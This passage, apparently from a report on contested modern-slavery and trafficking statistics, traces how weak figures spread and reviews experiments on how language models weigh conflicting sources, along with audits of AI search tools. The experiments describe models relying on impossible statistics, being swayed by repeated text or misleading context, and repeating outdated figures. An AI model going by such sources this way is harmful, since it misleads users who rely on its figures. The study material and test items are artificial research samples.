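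The correction misdescribes the estimate for runaways as a guess that 35 per cent of those away for a week or longer were at risk. In the original table, 35 per cent is the share of runaways who stayed away that long, and the study counted about two-thirds of that group as at risk. The criticism still holds, because the two-thirds figure is also an assumption, but anyone who copied this detail from the correction would spread a new mistake.

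### An average age of 13

The same study is the usual source for the claim that children enter prostitution at an average age of 13, or of 12 to 14. Estes and Weiner reported an "age range of entry" of 11 to 13 for the boys they interviewed and 12 to 14 for the girls, based on 63 boys and 107 girls, and cited four earlier studies with similar results. The sentence before that range in their report gives 13 as the girls' average age of first intercourse, so some writers may have picked up the wrong number.

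A study that interviews only children in prostitution will always find a low age of entry. Its sample excludes a woman who entered at 25 and a girl of 14 who will enter at 17. The result therefore cannot describe everyone in prostitution, and it probably understates the age of entry even for those who start as minors.

Federal agencies nevertheless repeated the claim. In June 2015 the congressman Randy Forbes wrote that the average child is "trafficked into the commercial sex trade industry" between the ages of 11 and 14. Gorman (2015) checked this for PolitiFact in *Sex traffickers start children at average age of 11 to 14*. Forbes's links led to the Department of Homeland Security, and his office also cited the FBI and the Congressional Research Service. Where these agencies named a source, it was the 2001 study. Estes told Gorman that the children interviewed were all runaways living on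 the street, that traffickers had not controlled any of them, and that nobody knew what the situation was in 2015. By then the claim presented a range as an average, used "trafficked" in place of "entry into prostitution", and relied on interviews from around 2000 to describe the present.

The anti-trafficking group Shared Hope International separately supported an average entry age of 12 to 14 with data on 96 girls whom police in Nevada had arrested. In *Is the average age of entry into sex trafficking*, Har (2013) calculated an average of 14.96 from the group's own chart. A researcher told Har that an average of 12 to 14 was "statistically impossible", which is too strong. But Finkelhor rightly objects that for every child who started at 16 or 17, another would have to have started at about 8 or 9.

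Polaris, which runs the US trafficking helpline, disowned the claim in January 2016, writing that it was "not actually supported by any data". Five months later, Reason (2016) reported on an Indiana billboard that gave 13 as "the average age kids are first used in the sex trade". Finkelhor and colleagues were still correcting the claim in 2017.

### Surges at the Super Bowl

The claim that sex trafficking surges at the Super Bowl is not based on any original study. Martin and Hill (2019), in *Debunking the Myth of 'Super Bowl Sex Trafficking'*, report that scholars trace the idea to the 2004 Athens Olympics, from which it spread to other sporting events. The Woodhull Foundation's *No, Sex Trafficking will not Spike During the Super Bowl* (2025) attributes an especially strong version to Greg Abbott, who as Texas attorney general in 2011 called the game "the single largest human-trafficking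 incident in the United States".

Figures came later, and at least one changed as it was repeated. The campaign group Traffick911 counted online advertisements for female escorts before the 2011 Super Bowl in Dallas and found a rise of 172 per cent over three weeks. In Carroll (2015), *Does sex trafficking increase around the Super Bowl?*, a senator cites this as "a 300 percent increase in the Internet ads regarding sex trafficking". Traffick911's count did not separate trafficking from other prostitution or compare those weeks with the rest of the year.

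Martin and Hill report that 76 per cent of 111 American newspaper stories from 2010 to 2016 asserted a link between the Super Bowl and sex trafficking, though they also give a count of 92 stories, which would be 83 per cent. Half of the stories gave figures, routinely without a source. The research they reviewed was much less dramatic. One analysis of about 37 million online sex advertisements found temporary increases around many events, including car races and a motorcycle rally. Interviews with sex workers during the Vancouver Olympics found fewer clients than usual.

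Advertisements are a poor measure of trafficking, so none of this rules out a small increase, but nobody has good evidence of a surge. According to the University of South Florida St. Petersburg, belief in a surge can produce apparent evidence of one. Police who expect more trafficking look harder for it and make more arrests, and the reporters in town for the game give those arrests more coverage.

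Several anti-trafficking organisations have corrected the claim that trafficking surges around major sporting events, including the Global Alliance Against Traffic in Women in 2011 and Polaris in 2014. Cast LA's *Human Trafficking Doesn't Spike With Major Sporting Events* adds that local services saw no more survivors during the 2022 Super Bowl in Los Angeles than a year earlier. Yet Hurd (2026), in *Human trafficking is real*, reported the annual expectation of a surge before that year's Super Bowl in California, and quoted a police sergeant on the regional trafficking task force who called it "a myth". Our Rescue's *The Truth About Human Trafficking at the Super Bowl* (2026) says more cautiously that current data make an increase difficult to determine. Four months later, Preble and O'Brien (2026), in *WC '26*, found the same warnings circulating before the football World Cup.

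### Helpline contacts as prevalence

Polaris's helpline data have a different problem, because the counts are real but people use them to answer the wrong question. According to NCJA, an American criminal justice association, the Washington Post reported that the helpline had identified 11,193 "potential cases" of trafficking and passed 3,353 of them, or 30 per cent, to the police. Staff record a potential case when a call or message contains signs of force, fraud or coercion. A Polaris spokeswoman said these are "not court cases or necessarily criminal cases". Harris and the new governor of Virginia both drew on Polaris data in January 2022.

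Polaris warns that "this data must not be confused with the prevalence of human trafficking". It believes that only a small part of the problem reaches the helpline. The number of contacts also depends on publicity. The director of a San Francisco anti-trafficking group told Hurd that calls rise during Super Bowl week, partly from survivors and partly from people who want to know what trafficking is. Anyone who treated the calls as a measure of prevalence could therefore mistake the effect of publicity for a rise in trafficking.

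### Why organisations publish and repeat weak numbers

The political scientist Joel Quirk, writing in openDemocracy's *The politics of numbers*, asks why campaign groups publish statistics they know to be "highly suspect". His answer is competition. The number of campaign groups has grown enormously since the 1970s, and they compete for attention, allies and money. A country ranking attracts journalists, gives its publisher a reputation for expertise and spreads the publisher's own definition of the problem. It is also fairly cheap, because researchers can assemble one from existing data, including other rankings. (Quirk accepts that money probably matters less to Walk Free, which has private funding.)

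Others repeat the numbers because they are easy to understand and seem objective. Questioning them is risky for a group in the same field, since it may suggest that the problem is smaller than people thought or that the group lacks the expertise it claims. Quirk's example is the old figure of 27 million slaves, which became a "fact" through repetition. Alexandra Yelderman, a law scholar quoted by the University of Notre Dame (2022), similarly thinks the Super Bowl claim persists because it is useful, for instance to companies that want to show support for a cause nobody opposes.

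Quirk cannot know what Walk Free intended, and an organisation can admit that a number has limitations without thinking it worthless. But the 2013 Index partly supports him. As Guth and colleagues note, prevalence made up 95 per cent of a country's score, although the Index itself called this component its "weakest, most approximate, measure".

Anne Gallagher, who had worked on trafficking for twenty years, was harsher in openDemocracy's *The Global Slavery Index*. She recounts that Bill Gates advised Walk Free's founder to quantify the problem because "if you can't measure it, it doesn't exist". The methods of the first two editions did not properly measure the problem. For Brazil, the 2014 edition gave a range from 45,006 to almost a million and settled on 155,300 without explanation. The researchers calculated South Africa's figure as if the country were 70 per cent like Western Europe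 and 30 per cent like the rest of Africa.

Gallagher also wondered why experts had said so little. She thought the ILO could have discredited the method, but it was short of money and had just become a partner in a fund that Walk Free launched. This is circumstantial evidence of the ILO's motive. The ILO later produced the Global Estimates jointly with Walk Free. That may confirm her suspicion, or the ILO may have been trying to improve the numbers from inside. Her examples come from 2013 and 2014, and Walk Free has since replaced the methods she described.

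### The case for a single figure

The best defence of publishing one number without a range comes from Seymour and Silverman, who suggest that error bars may not always be needed. They argue that a clinical trial needs an error range to establish whether one treatment is better than another, whereas a global slavery estimate is meant to move governments, businesses and the public to act. For that purpose, they consider a single figure with its supporting discussion "a very important achievement".

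British experience supports them. By their account, the Home Office's 2014 estimate was pivotal in the process that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015, which prompted action in other countries. They credit the estimate with this influence even though they now regard it as far too low. One can argue more generally that if a government ought to act whether the true number is 20 million or 80 million, the range doesn't affect that decision. A very wide range may even do harm by giving officials an excuse to wait for better data.

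This is persuasive for a campaigner when the question is only whether to act. It fails when the campaigner asks for money to go to one country or one kind of exploitation, or claims that a programme is working, because the size of the error then matters. Turner, an anti-trafficking advocate at the University of Denver, warned in 2014 that misleading statistics misdirect scarce resources and, once exposed, damage the whole movement's credibility.

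A campaign does not seem to need a dramatic number to get attention. Before the 2018 Super Bowl in Minneapolis, Martin and Hill helped a local committee replace the story that trafficking surges around the game with the message that it happens all year round. About two-thirds of the local newspaper coverage did not support the surge story, and the committee still counted 34 million "media impressions", an industry estimate of how many people a campaign reaches. This is only one case, and the committee had more than a million dollars in money and donated services.

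The defence is weaker for journalists, because readers expect a news story to tell them what is known rather than recruit them. A headline has room for only one number, but the article has room for the producer, the year and a sentence on uncertainty. In a short item, it may be excusable to leave out the range but not the producer, because readers then can't find the "supporting discussion" on which Seymour and Silverman rely. Their argument is about error bars, so it doesn't justify changing the definition or crediting the wrong institution.

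The defence hardly applies to a reference source, such as an encyclopedia, a database or an AI assistant answering a factual question. Someone who asks how many people are in modern slavery has not asked to be persuaded that the problem matters, and some users will rely on the figure to compare countries or divide a budget.

Adding a range can also mislead readers. Finkelhor and colleagues advise against writing that estimates of children in prostitution run "from 1,400 to 2.4 million", because readers will assume that experts produced both figures and that the truth lies in between. The lower figure is a count of arrests, and the higher one is a guess that was doubled three times. They recommend stating in short articles that no credible estimate exists.

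### Copies and independent sources

This repetition leaves language models with misleading text to learn from and search. A search for the age at which children enter prostitution could return pages by a congressman, the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and a charity. Several of these pages may rest on the same 170 interviews, even though they look like independent sources.

The difference matters because independent estimates can correct each other's errors and copies cannot. Suppose that *n* estimates each have a typical error of σ, and that ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for fully independent estimates to 1 for copies. The typical error of their average is

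σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

If five independent estimates are each typically wrong by 10 million, their average is typically wrong by about 4.5 million. If all five are copies of one estimate, averaging them leaves the error at 10 million. Many real cases fall in between. If the estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.5, for example, the average is typically wrong by about 7.7 million. Guth and colleagues point out that experts in this field influence one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

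Exact agreement is often a sign of copying. Two separate surveys of a hidden population would almost never both arrive at 49.6 million, so if a second page gives that number, its publisher very probably copied it from the first. A more reliable test is to check whether the publisher collected its own data and, if not, to follow the citations back to someone who did. Neither test works on a sentence that has lost its source, and a model that learned the number from thousands of such sentences has no citations to follow.

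Many anti-trafficking groups removed unproven claims from their websites after the Washington Post's fact checks in 2015, but copies remain elsewhere, and a model's training text may include the old pages.

The corrections also rely partly on shared sources. Both PolitiFact articles on the age of entry use Finkelhor as an expert source, and both Hurd and the University of South Florida St. Petersburg rely on Martin and Hill's review for the Super Bowl. The corrections are still better supported than the claims, because they show where the numbers came from and why they are unreliable. Counting pages on each side would not reveal this difference. Experiments can test how much such counts influence language models.

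## How language models weigh competing sources and numbers

When an assistant searches the web for a contested number, it often finds documents that disagree, and its language model has to turn them into one answer. Researchers study this step by writing conflicting documents and changing one feature at a time, such as who makes a claim, how technical it sounds or how often it appears. None of the experiments described here used slavery or trafficking figures, so applying their results to those figures is an inference.

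### A lone source with impressive statistics

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Amazon researchers Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about one quantity. Depending on the version, the quantity was the share of customers a company keeps, the return on an advertising campaign, or the share of a county's population with a disease. The last is a prevalence estimate, so it comes closest to slavery figures. In that version, a senior health officer, a state laboratory, a network of school nurses and an epidemiologist each give a number, and the model must reply with a single estimate.

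The researchers varied only the message from the analyst (an epidemiologist in the disease version) and kept the other three the same. Some of the analyst's messages gave only a number. Others also described a suitable method, with ordinary supporting statistics, with no statistics, or with a statistic that could not be right. The rest used technical jargon that did not fit the task.

The most obvious impossible statistic is in the customer version. The analyst reports that the company keeps 75 per cent of its customers, based on 2,400 accounts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74.97 to 75.03. A sample of that size would give an interval of roughly 73.3 to 76.7, so the stated one is nearly 60 times too narrow. In the advertising version, the analyst reports a p-value (a measure of how surprising the result would be if the campaign had no effect) lower than an experiment of that size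 could produce. In the disease version, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, which is far above anything published for such data, though perhaps implausible rather than impossible.

Pradhan and Goley measured how far each answer moved towards the analyst with a Source Preference Index:

SPI = (ŷ − c) ÷ (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's number and c is the average of the other sources' numbers. An index of 0 means the model's estimate matches the average of the other sources, and 1 means it matches the analyst's number.

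In one trial with Claude Opus 4.5, the epidemiologist put prevalence at 10.5 per cent, while the other three sources gave 2.5, 3.0 and 2.8 per cent, an average of 2.77. The model answered 8.5 per cent:

(8.5 − 2.77) ÷ (10.5 − 2.77) = 0.74

The model had therefore moved about three-quarters of the way towards the epidemiologist's figure, despite the other three. It wrote in its reasoning that the correlation of 0.97 "could reflect overfitting", meaning that the epidemiologist's calculation might fit its own data too closely to be reliable elsewhere. It then cited the same correlation as a reason to rely on the epidemiologist.

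Across all trials in which the analyst appeared alone, a bare number had little influence. Adding a suitable method and valid statistics raised the index by 0.445 on average. Part of that rise came from the statistics rather than the description of the method, and impossible statistics produced about 74 per cent of that part. (This figure is unrelated to the 0.74 above.) Averaged over the six models, the index was about 0.56 with valid statistics and 0.51 with impossible ones. Jargon that did not fit the task had hardly any effect, so the models were not responding to just any technical vocabulary.

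It is reasonable to rely more on a source that describes a sound method. But an impossible statistic should add no credibility, and arguably it should count against the source, since it suggests a mistake or fabrication. The models still favoured the analyst with impossible statistics when the researchers asked only which source was most credible, not for an estimate, so they were not merely drifting towards a precise-looking number. They chose that analyst in 76 to 100 per cent of trials, compared with 7 to 36 per cent for the analyst with a bare number.

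The six models were Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

### Finding the flaw and relying on the source anyway

The same models could often find the flaw when they saw the analyst's message alone and were told to review it. All six identified the impossible interval in at least 95 per cent of reviews. Five identified the excessive correlation in 75 to 97 per cent, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20 per cent. No model identified the p-value flaw in more than 23 per cent. Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that named the specific flaw, because under these instructions the models criticised every valid message too.

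In the four-source chat, the models rarely raised the problem. Their written reasoning questioned the impossible interval in 12 to 29 per cent of trials and the other two flaws in about 6 per cent or fewer. Even after questioning the interval, they went on to endorse the analyst in roughly half to three-quarters of cases. (These rates leave out GPT-5.4, whose reasoning was not available, and they come from another model that classified the text, with only moderate agreement with a human reader about what counts as questioning.)

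Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect bad statistics but do not use this ability when they combine sources. Their breakdown by subject supports this less evenly than the summary suggests. In the advertising version, the models mostly could not find the flaw even when asked, so they had little ability to leave unused. In the customer version, three of the models did discount the impossible interval, as the researchers think a rational reader should. The analyst had 60 per cent of the total influence on Opus's answers both with the impossible interval and with no statistics at all. The corresponding figures were 44 and 44 per cent for Sonnet, and 46 and 45 per cent for GPT-5.4.

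The disease version is the clearest evidence for their conclusion. Most models could identify the flaw on its own, but in the chat all six gave the analyst slightly more influence when the correlation was impossible than when it was valid. For Sonnet, the share was 88 per cent compared with 84. Finding the flaw in this version also takes some specialist knowledge, as it does with most errors in slavery estimates.

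The researchers also examined the internal activity of two of the models, Qwen and OLMo. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a property of the text from that activity, and tested each probe on a subject that was not in its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes trained to tell valid statistics from impossible ones scored 0.87 and 0.88 when the message appeared alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 in the four-source chat. Probes trained to tell suitable methods from unsuitable ones still scored 0.83 and 0.92 in that chat. So when the two models compare sources, they seem to retain general information about whether a method sounds right, but not about whether the numbers are possible.

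One explanation Pradhan and Goley offer is that statistics in published text are almost always consistent with each other, so training does little to teach a model to check them. They did not test this directly. Further training made OLMo, the only model whose successive versions they compared, much better at separating suitable from unsuitable methods, but barely changed how it treated impossible numbers.

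### Telling a model to check the numbers

Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions meant to make models more careful. One, a general request to think critically about all sources, made almost no difference. Another, a request to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, made all six models rely less on impossible statistics but also less on valid ones. Sonnet's reliance on valid statistics fell slightly more than its reliance on impossible ones.

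The third instruction was a checklist that named the kinds of error in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for the sample. It was deliberately unrealistic, since a developer would not normally know in advance which errors to list. The table gives the index with and without the checklist.

| Model | Impossible statistics, no instruction | Valid statistics, no instruction | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
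|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The researchers describe the overall result as blanket scepticism, meaning that the instructions made models doubt sound figures along with unsound ones. This is a fair description of the second instruction for most models, but it is too strong for the checklist, which widened the gap in reliance between valid and impossible statistics in every model, from an average of 0.04 to 0.18. However, the checklist also cut Sonnet's reliance on valid statistics from 0.72 to 0.42 and made Qwen and OLMo rely more on impossible ones.

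The side effect matters for contested statistics because a developer may be tempted to tell an assistant to distrust them. The assistant could then discount a household survey of 77,914 people about as much as a guess that someone doubled three times.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

In half of the trials, Pradhan and Goley added a remark hinting at a personal stake to the analyst's message. In the customer version, for example, the analyst writes "Same model I built when I sourced them", which implies that the analyst had brought this company to the firm as an investment. They added similar remarks about the outside institution and the third party. This part of the experiment most resembles the case of an advocacy body that publishes figures on the problem it campaigns against.

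The remarks made almost no difference. Disclosure moved the index towards the analyst by 0.018 on average, about 4% of the effect of a good method with statistics. One of the researchers read 100 samples of the models' reasoning and found a conflict of interest mentioned in only three.

But this was a weak test. The remarks were oblique, and a person could easily miss their meaning too. In the disease version, some did not describe conflicts of interest. One was that the epidemiologist had presented the model at a conference, and another was that the model had predicted a surge two weeks before the state's own monitoring did, which is a reason to trust it. The researchers also report a single figure for disclosure that combines remarks about the analyst with remarks about the other sources, though the two should push the index in opposite directions.

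The result therefore shows that models ignored hints, but not how they would respond if told plainly that an estimate's producer campaigns on the issue. A large response would not necessarily be an improvement, since a model that discounted every number from a campaign group would be judging the producer instead of the evidence.

### Which kinds of source models favour

The name attached to a claim can affect whether a language model accepts it, even when the evidence is identical. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this with invented people, places and products, so that the models could not have learned the answers in training. Each question came with two tables that differed in only one detail, and the model had to choose between the two versions. For example, a civil registry might list a woman's date of birth as 15 October 1986, while a social media user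 gives 14 August 1987.

Instead of recording only the choice, the researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each option. They did this once without naming any sources and once with the sources named:

source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

If a model gives the first date a probability of 50 per cent without sources and 62 per cent when the date is attributed to a civil registry, its preference for the registry over the other source is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any preference for the date itself. The researchers also ran each question with the tables in both orders, because many models favour either the first table or the last.

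Researchers tested 13 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families. All 13 favoured information with a named source over information without one. The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and individual people and social media users last, and 11 of the 13 models placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The preference for larger circulation disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models were not simply favouring bigger numbers.

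Nothing in the tables showed which date was right, so the best answer was often that the question could not be answered. When the researchers offered "Can't be answered" as a third option, nine of the 13 models still gave it an average probability of 20 per cent or less. The same tendency to choose an answer without enough evidence would do harm on questions about how common trafficking is in the United States, where the government states that its data cannot support a prevalence estimate.

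*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, on numerical questions such as a country's ratio of teachers to pupils in a given year. The researchers then told the model that a real, named news outlet had given a different answer, and asked again. The outlet's answer was either correct or a third, half, double or triple the true value. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the models revised their answers about as much for unreliable outlets as for reliable ones. An outlet's popularity had roughly twice as much influence as its reliability, though neither had much. Larger and newer models were better at moving towards true numbers, but no better at distinguishing reliable outlets from unreliable ones.

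The two results are compatible, because a model may distinguish between types of source, such as a government registry and an anonymous account, without distinguishing a careful newspaper from a careless one. Producers of slavery figures are similarly hard to tell apart, since most have official-sounding names and publish reports with a methods section. In the later study, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that simple instructions, such as asking the model to rate a source's reliability before answering, improved discernment somewhat. Asking a model to take care therefore need not make it sceptical of every source.

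Labels that suggest expertise also influence models. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models that received conflicting advice from a person and from another language model seldom changed their answers. When the person was labelled an expert, they did so in about 7 per cent of cases on two of the question sets. When they did change, they mostly moved towards the expert's advice, which influenced them strongly even when it was wrong.

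None of these experiments included campaign groups as a source type. Schuster and colleagues also stress that their ranking describes what models do and is not a standard to aim for, because lobbyists can capture institutions and marginalized people may know things that official accounts leave out.

### Repetition against credibility

A search for a slavery figure may return one original and many copies. Schuster and colleagues tested how copies affect a model by setting a government source, the kind models favoured most, against social media users in three arrangements.

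| What the model saw besides the government's table | Average shift in preference (percentage points) | Side the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 | Social media |
| The same user's table twice | 30.0 | Social media |
| One table with two users named above it | 6.2 | Government |

Repeated text, rather than the number of people behind it, changed the models' preferences. Two users who agree are at least weak evidence that their version is right. The same user posting the same table twice adds no evidence, yet it had almost as large an effect and reversed every model's preference. When both users appeared above a single table, the models had the same information as in the first arrangement but mostly stayed with the government.

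Software could therefore merge duplicate passages before the model reads them and list all the publishers above one copy. This would be harder on the real web than in the experiment, because campaign pages and news stories repeat the figure of 50 million in many wordings. Schuster and colleagues also point out that merging passages without regard to their sources would not always be right.

The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of each source and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. These instructions weakened the effect but in most cases did not restore the original ranking, although they did for the largest Llama model.

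They had more success with further training, which they tried on Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models. They kept one copy of the model unchanged as a "teacher" and adjusted a second copy, the "student", to reduce this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the original model's. The second term penalises the student whenever a repeated table changes its answer. The researchers trained the student on conflicts between newspapers and individuals, then tested it on governments and social media users, neither of which appeared in training.

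The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the shift caused by repetition from 45.9 to 9.55 points (79.2 per cent) in questions that set a government source against information with no source. The model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference for the government source. In questions that set a government source against social media, the shift fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. These results are good, but they come from one small model answering multiple-choice questions. The method requires retraining the model, so it doesn't help ordinary users of commercial assistants.

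Misleading context can make a language model give wrong answers to questions it otherwise answers reliably. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent. A model that has reliably learned the figure of 49.6 million could likewise give an older or distorted figure if most of its search results support that one.

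Later work suggests that the effect of repetition varies between models. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) showed four small models a simulated social media feed in which one post appeared five times, then asked them to rate that post and some new ones. Gemma-3-4B rated repeated posts as more true, much as people do. GPT-5-nano did not, and it was mildly sceptical of them in other respects. The test included no conflicting sources, so it does not contradict the earlier result. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes earlier research in which models favoured repeated statements when facts in a long text conflicted. Anyone choosing a model for this kind of question would still have to test that model.

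### Measuring whether an answer admits a conflict

Besides picking the better source, a model should report when good sources disagree. Most automatic accuracy checks do not test for this. They typically pass a claim if any one document supports it, even if another contradicts it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that assesses each document separately.

A language model first splits the answer into short factual claims. It then labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. From these labels the researchers calculate two scores, and for both of them lower is better:

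count score = claims in conflict ÷ all claims

ratio score = average over claims of [contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)]

In a worked example, four of an answer's six claims are in conflict, so the count score is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. A conventional check would have given the answer full marks because every claim had some support.

The wording of a claim can change its score. Suppose a search returns the 2022 announcement that modern slavery had risen by 10 million, two campaign pages that repeat it, and an article by a scholar who disputes it. Three documents support the claim "modern slavery rose by 10 million" and one contradicts it, so the claim is in conflict, with a ratio of 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. The claim "the producers reported a rise of 10 million, which some researchers dispute" should not be in conflict, because the method counts a document as supporting a claim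 even if it supports only part of the claim.

The labelling works well. Liu and colleagues tested it on 2,293 claims from existing collections, using Gemini-3.5-Flash to do the labelling. The model scored 0.94 out of 1 on a standard measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. Two other models did almost as well.

They then had GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B write three-paragraph reports on 100 contentious topics, using conflicting web pages as sources. About half the claims in the reports were in conflict. Instructions to hedge and acknowledge disagreement barely changed this. GPT-5.4-Mini's score went from 0.513 to 0.504, and to 0.502 with more detailed rules. Qwen3-32B's score was worse with the detailed rules, at 0.558 compared with 0.539.

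Part of this may be a flaw in the measure. The detailed rules required the models to attribute information to its source, which can produce sentences of the form "A reports X; B reports Y". Liu and colleagues suspect that splitting such a sentence produces two one-sided claims, both counted as conflicts, even though the whole report is balanced. If so, the measure penalises wording that suits contested statistics particularly well, and the figure of one half overstates how often the models hid a disagreement.

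Feeding the detected conflicts back to a model improved its answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the researchers had four models answer from search results, check their answers for conflicts and then answer again. Accuracy rose by about 1 to 4 percentage points for all four. Where the check found a conflict, the second attempt corrected 37 to 74 per cent of the wrong answers and made fewer than 4 per cent of the right ones wrong.

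One of the spoiled answers was about whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. The model first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. After the check, it answered that chewing was illegal too, because that claim appeared on several authoritative-looking pages. In trafficking statistics, pages that repeat an average age of 13 for entry into prostitution could have the same effect, especially as some of them belong to federal agencies.

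The measure cannot correct for this because it gives every document equal weight. Copies can also improve an answer's score. In the invented search above, the claim that modern slavery rose would have one document on each side and a ratio of 0.5 without the two campaign pages. With them, the ratio falls to 0.25, which counts as better although the copies add no evidence. The count score stays the same, so it is the safer of the two where copying is common. Liu and colleagues suggest weighting documents by reliability. In a small trial, asking one model to assess the documents' trustworthiness before answering raised accuracy only from 85.03 to 85.19 per cent.

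The researchers also count some differences in date as conflicts, such as population figures for the same town from different years. A page that still gives 40.3 million would therefore probably count against an answer of 49.6 million, unless the answer included the year of its figure, 2021.

### Applying the results to slavery figures

The Global Estimates have most of the features that increased reliance on a source in these experiments. They carry the names of two UN agencies, describe their methods at length and give a narrow confidence interval for adult forced labour. Models would therefore probably rely on them heavily, and the interval would probably increase that reliance even though simple arithmetic casts doubt on it. Models can reasonably rely on these estimates, which are the most thorough global ones available, but are likely to err by repeating the figure as confidently as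 it is presented.

Estimates that compete with the official ones could benefit in the same way. Walby and Francis's proposal to raise the total to 65.3 million is a single source that contradicts the usual figure, and it uses technical language and exact numbers, much like the analyst in the chat. A model that retrieved it might shift its estimate a long way towards 65 million, although Walby and Francis call the proposal tentative.

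A model that preferred government sources would make a different error in the United Kingdom. It would favour the Home Office's estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 victims over Walk Free's 122,000, although Silverman himself now regards the Home Office figure as much too low.

It is harder to predict what a model would do when one careful methods report disagrees with twenty campaign pages. In the chat experiment, no passage appeared twice, because each source gave its number once and in its own words. In the repetition experiment, no source described a method. None of these studies kept a slavery estimate and its methods the same while changing the producer's label, for example from "UN agency" to "anti-slavery campaign group". *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) uses this kind of design for other tasks, changing the source label but not the content of the disagreement, and researchers could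 adapt it.

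## How accurately assistants report figures and name their sources

In an audit, testers ask public assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini ordinary questions and check the answers that users would see. An answer containing a figure can fail in four ways.

| Failure | Example with a slavery figure |
|---|---|
| Wrong number | "About 40 million people are in modern slavery today", which repeats the 2017 estimate |
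| Right number, wrong definition | "49.6 million people are victims of trafficking" |
| Missing or wrong source | "According to the US government, 49.6 million people are in modern slavery" |
| Source that does not support the claim | A link after "49.6 million" to a page that does not contain the figure |

One answer can have several of these faults, and the published audits do not always separate them.

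### Wrong numbers

The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) reports a test, run on 4 and 5 June 2025, that asked AI search tools how much the UK economy had grown or shrunk, "quarter by quarter for 1973". The question has an official answer, but the testers expected only a few specialist websites to have such old figures. The table shows the percentage changes the tools gave.

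| Tool | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Gemini | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Copilot, first run | 5.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Copilot, second run | 4.9 | 0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT | 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Google's search summary (two figures for some quarters) | 9.6 | 6.5 | 3.4 and 5.8 | 3.7 and 13.2 |
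| Perplexity | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Duck.ai | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 without web access, four runs | −1.5 to 0.5 | −0.4 to 0.8 | −1.9 to 1.9 | −0.9 to 3.6 |

Claude and DuckDuckGo's search assistant gave no figures, and a version of DeepSeek without web access gave only numbers it labelled hypothetical. The testers listed 15 results from 11 tools or versions of tools, and two of those results were entirely right.

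Repeating the question often changed the answer. Perplexity gave different figures every time, and ChatGPT was nearly right at first but declined to answer on a later day. Gemini was right in the only run the report lists, but it might have answered differently if asked again. Google's search summary was far off, even though the first result below it was the correct official page.

ChatGPT's small error is the most instructive one for slavery figures. The UK's statistical office had revised its figures for the first two quarters sometime after 2018 but left the old page online, and ChatGPT accurately copied an outdated official number from that page. An assistant that finds the 2017 edition of the Global Estimates could make the same mistake by reporting 40.3 million. The testers suspect that Copilot's first answer also came from a superseded page. If so, it was a different page, because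 Copilot's figures differ from ChatGPT's in all four quarters.

The testers used only one question and acknowledge that they are "only scratching the surface", so their results do not give a general error rate. They recommend connecting assistants to StatGPT, a tool by the International Monetary Fund and the software company EPAM that fetches figures directly from official databases. That should help with figures on economic growth, but it would help less with figures on slavery, because the estimates themselves are disputed.

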